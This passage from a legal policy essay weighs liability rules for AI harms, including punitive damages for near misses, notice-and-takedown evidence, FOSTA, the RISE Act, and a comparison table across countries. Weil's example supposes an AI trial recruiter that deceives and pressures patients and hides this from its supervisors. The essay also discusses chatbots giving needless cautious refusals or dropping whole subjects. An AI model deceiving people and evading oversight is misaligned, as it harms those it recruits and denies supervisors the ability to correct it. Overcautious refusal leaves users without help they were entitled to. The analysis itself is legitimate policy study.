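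Private insurers also could not cover the largest losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any insurer could pay. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would therefore make the leading developers share the part of a catastrophic loss that the responsible company could not pay, much as US insurers cover the customers of an insolvent competitor. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. CSIS proposes preparing a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that capped nuclear operators' liability and made them insure up to the cap. In 2024 Weil rejected that model for AI because a cap relieves developers of liability for the extreme risks they most need to consider.

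### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for disasters that almost happened. In one of his examples, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

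Shavell gives a more general reason for damages above the actual harm. If a company that dumps waste at night is caught one time in four, it must pay four times the harm whenever it is caught, or dumping will be profitable. Weil extends this to companies that escape payment because the disaster would bankrupt them or destroy the courts. By the same logic, if only half of near misses like the one in Weil's example reached a court, the award would have to double to $4 billion.

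US law would have to change first. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his academic article, Weil explains that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Courts are also wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss, and this award would be 200 times larger.

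Estimating the risk would be harder still. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the award would fall to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by more than that. Weil answers that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier, before the system has failed in a revealing way. That is true, but a regulator can correct a rule the following year, while one mistaken verdict could bankrupt a company.

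The method also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe, and Weil accepts that it would fail if developers didn't expect them to. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil would therefore base the award on how far the precautions that prevent the small harm also prevent the large one.

### What notice rules and FOSTA did

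There is more evidence about liability after notice than about the other rules. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright, through ten Dutch internet providers. It then sent each provider a false copyright complaint, and seven of the ten removed the essay. In a smaller test with a passage from John Stuart Mill, a British provider deleted the passage without question, while an American one first asked the complainant for a statement under penalty of perjury.

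Both experiments appear in a list of studies on over-removal from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021). The list also includes a 2019 survey in which only 34% of people said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong. But the results vary. In a study of requests to remove Israeli pages from Google's search results, at least 88% of the actual copyright requests identified clear infringements, and only 5% concerned material that was probably lawful. Most of the research is about copyright, and supporters of free expression did much of it. The list's compiler would like comparable data on how often services leave unlawful material up.

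These studies support keeping immunity for the forum in version A more than they support it for a chatbot. A host loses almost nothing by deleting somebody else's post, but a developer that blocks an answer makes its own product less useful, and it can often correct the answer instead. But someone whose post is deleted may complain, while someone who gets a cautious refusal may never learn that a better answer existed. None of the studies measured refusals by chatbots.

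FOSTA, a 2018 law, offers evidence about removing immunity. It created an exception to Section 230 for some sex trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that prosecutors had used the new crime once by March 2021 and that no victim had won damages under the matching civil provision. Yet many people running websites in this market moved them abroad, where police found it harder to collect evidence. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review article, concludes that the law's practical effects far exceeded its use in court.

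Some of those effects had another cause. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex, five days before FOSTA became law, which would have frightened its competitors even without the law. But the seizure can't explain why Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section, including lawful ads, in March 2018, two days after Congress passed the bill and two weeks before the seizure.

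An AI developer could likewise withdraw a whole subject, such as medicine, before any court ordered it to pay. The pressure to do so would probably be weaker than under FOSTA, which threatened website operators with up to 25 years in prison. Craigslist also gave up a section that earned it little, while health questions attract paying users to a chatbot. The lesson about relocation applies more directly, because people can download an open-weight model from a developer beyond the reach of American courts.

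Evidence on investment is thinner. Copia Institute's *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (2020) estimates that Section 230 led to two to three times more investment in American internet platforms than the EU's narrower protection would have. The trade group NetChoice, whose members benefit from the immunity, hosts the study. The United States also had more venture capital and a single large market with one main language, so the immunity may explain only part of the difference.

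### The RISE Act and other conditional safe harbours

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on 12 June 2025. It would shield a developer from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI for a client and the AI makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's instructions, including hidden ones, and a model card describing the system's training data, tests and limits. It could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety from the instructions. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

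The bill would not affect version D, because the woman asked the chatbot herself. If her doctor had asked it and passed on the dose, the developer could be immune, leaving her to sue the doctor. Immunity makes sense if the doctor could have caught the mistake, and publication would help doctors learn which answers to check.

But the bill requires developers to disclose a weakness, not to fix it. A developer could accurately disclose how often its model gets doses wrong, skip a cheap dose check and still be immune, unless a court found that reckless. In the worked example, the developer would save $20 million and patients or their doctors would bear $30 million more in harm. A better bill would also require precautions that pass Hand's test, though deciding which ones pass would bring back much of the cost of a negligence trial. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Responsible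 Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced.

California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have given immunity to developers certified under standards set by private organisations accredited by the state attorney general. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A certified developer would also lose its reason to reduce risk in ways the standard doesn't cover. Connecticut's new pilot scheme avoids part of this problem, because certification will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

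### The medicine case under each law and each rule

The table applies present law and the six rules to the woman who took too many painkillers. In the rows for countries, "No" means she normally cannot recover from the company, "Fault" means she must prove carelessness, and "Defect" means she must prove a defect but not carelessness. In the rows for rules, "Suits" means the rule fits that version, "Weak" means it protects her too little, and "Harsh" means it causes too great a loss of speech, useful services or small providers. A question mark means the answer is disputed.

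| Law or rule | A: forum post | B: recommended post | C: AI summary | D: chatbot | E: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No? | Fault? | Fault? | Fault |
| EU, new products | No | No? | Fault? | Defect? | Defect |
| India | No | No? | Fault? | Fault? | Fault |
| Brazil | No | No | Fault? | Defect? | Defect? |
| UK | No | No? | Fault? | Fault | Fault |
| China | Fault? | Fault? | Fault | Fault? | Fault |
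| Full immunity | Suits | Suits? | Weak? | Weak | Weak |
| Liability after notice | Suits? | Suits? | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Negligence | Harsh | Suits? | Suits | Suits | Suits |
| Strict liability | Harsh | Harsh | Harsh? | Harsh? | Suits? |
| Supervised risk duties | Harsh | Suits | Suits | Suits | Suits |
| Conditional safe harbour | Not needed | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

In version A, Chinese law makes the forum share liability for a user's wrongful act that it should have noticed, but an honest mistake about a dose may not count as wrongful. If the forum were liable only after being notified of a harmful post, it would have to read its members' warnings. But it might also remove harmless posts to avoid liability, so immunity is the safer choice for a small forum.

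In version B, American courts disagree about whether recommending a post counts as publishing it. In the EU and the UK, choosing an audience might give the network enough control to end its hosting exemption. An Indian court could decide that the network "selected the receiver" and so lost its protection. In China, recommending the post makes it easier to prove what the network should have noticed, but liability still requires that the author did something wrong. Brazil presumes fault for paid boosts of unlawful content, but this case doesn't involve one.

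Immunity for the network protects lawful speech, but it applies regardless of what the network knew about her distress. A notice rule would cover only posts that somebody had reported. Negligence suits version B if the claim is about how the system treats people in distress, but it is too harsh if it requires the network to vet each post. Supervised duties fit better than any of these rules. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether it would escape being sued, and administrative costs. A company whose feed slightly harms many people will often escape being sued. Hilbert cites a review of 151 audits in which roughly 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful, but few of those would produce an injury that a claimant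 could trace.

Liability in Version C is disputed in most countries because the model worded the summary but took the dose from a web page. If the search company is immune, the claimant can still sue the page's author when the summary was accurate, but may have nobody to sue when the model dropped a warning. Strict liability could make search companies stop summarising medical pages, although a company that reworded a page wrongly would have caused the harm itself.

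The disputes in version D differ by country. An American developer can still plead Section 230 or free speech, and an Indian developer can argue that its model's answer came from third parties. In the EU, the question is whether wrong advice is a defect in the software or only information. Brazilian courts would have to decide whether wrong advice makes a service defective under the consumer code. Chinese courts would have to decide whether the Hangzhou court's tolerance of ordinary errors extends to medicine. Strict liability is harsh for a general chatbot, since a book publisher would not face it for the same mistake. It is easier to justify for an app sold to calculate doses.

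The case for strict liability is strongest in version E, because the agent acted on a decision the woman had handed over to it. Strict liability would be less fair if she had approved the order after seeing a clear warning. Brazil's consumer code raises the same question about defects as it does in version D. The entries for India, the UK and China rest on ordinary fault rules.

Supervised duties would supplement a liability rule in every version, since they pay her nothing, and they would overburden a volunteer forum. A safe harbour might work well for versions D and E if it required tested dose limits, but it would be too weak if it required only documents.

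### Objections to strict liability and to immunity

In reply to Ramakrishnan's objection, Weil argues that governments should use grants, tax credits and prizes to pay developers for the benefits they create but can't charge for, instead of letting them leave their victims uncompensated. This reply is sound if governments do pay the subsidies. A legislature that imposed liability without them would still drive out some useful services.

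One legal objection to strict liability is that American courts reserve it for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Weil compares blasting, which is uncommon, with chatting with an AI model, which is not. One answer is that developing the most advanced models is uncommon, because very few companies do it. Another is that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, as Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). His argument about levels of activity supports this, because careful people still cause some harm they don't pay for, however common the activity is.

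Others object that the developer would pay for what deployers and users did, but courts can reduce that unfairness by dividing responsibility.

The main complaint against continued immunity is that it leaves injured people without compensation. Defenders of immunity answer that injured people can sue whoever wrote the words. That may work in version A, if the member can be identified and has money, but not in version D.

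Opponents also say that an immune company has little reason to be careful. Supporters reply that customers will leave a service that hurts them. According to Shavell's analysis, this pressure works when customers can see the risk and would suffer the harm themselves, so it is weakest when errors are hidden or harm people who aren't customers.

A third complaint is that immunity now shelters some of the richest companies in the world. An essay in Lawfare responds that immunity matters most to start-ups, which cannot hire as many moderators as Facebook and YouTube can. Legislators could limit the immunity to small services, but a small company can deploy a powerful model that somebody else built, so size is a poor guide to danger.
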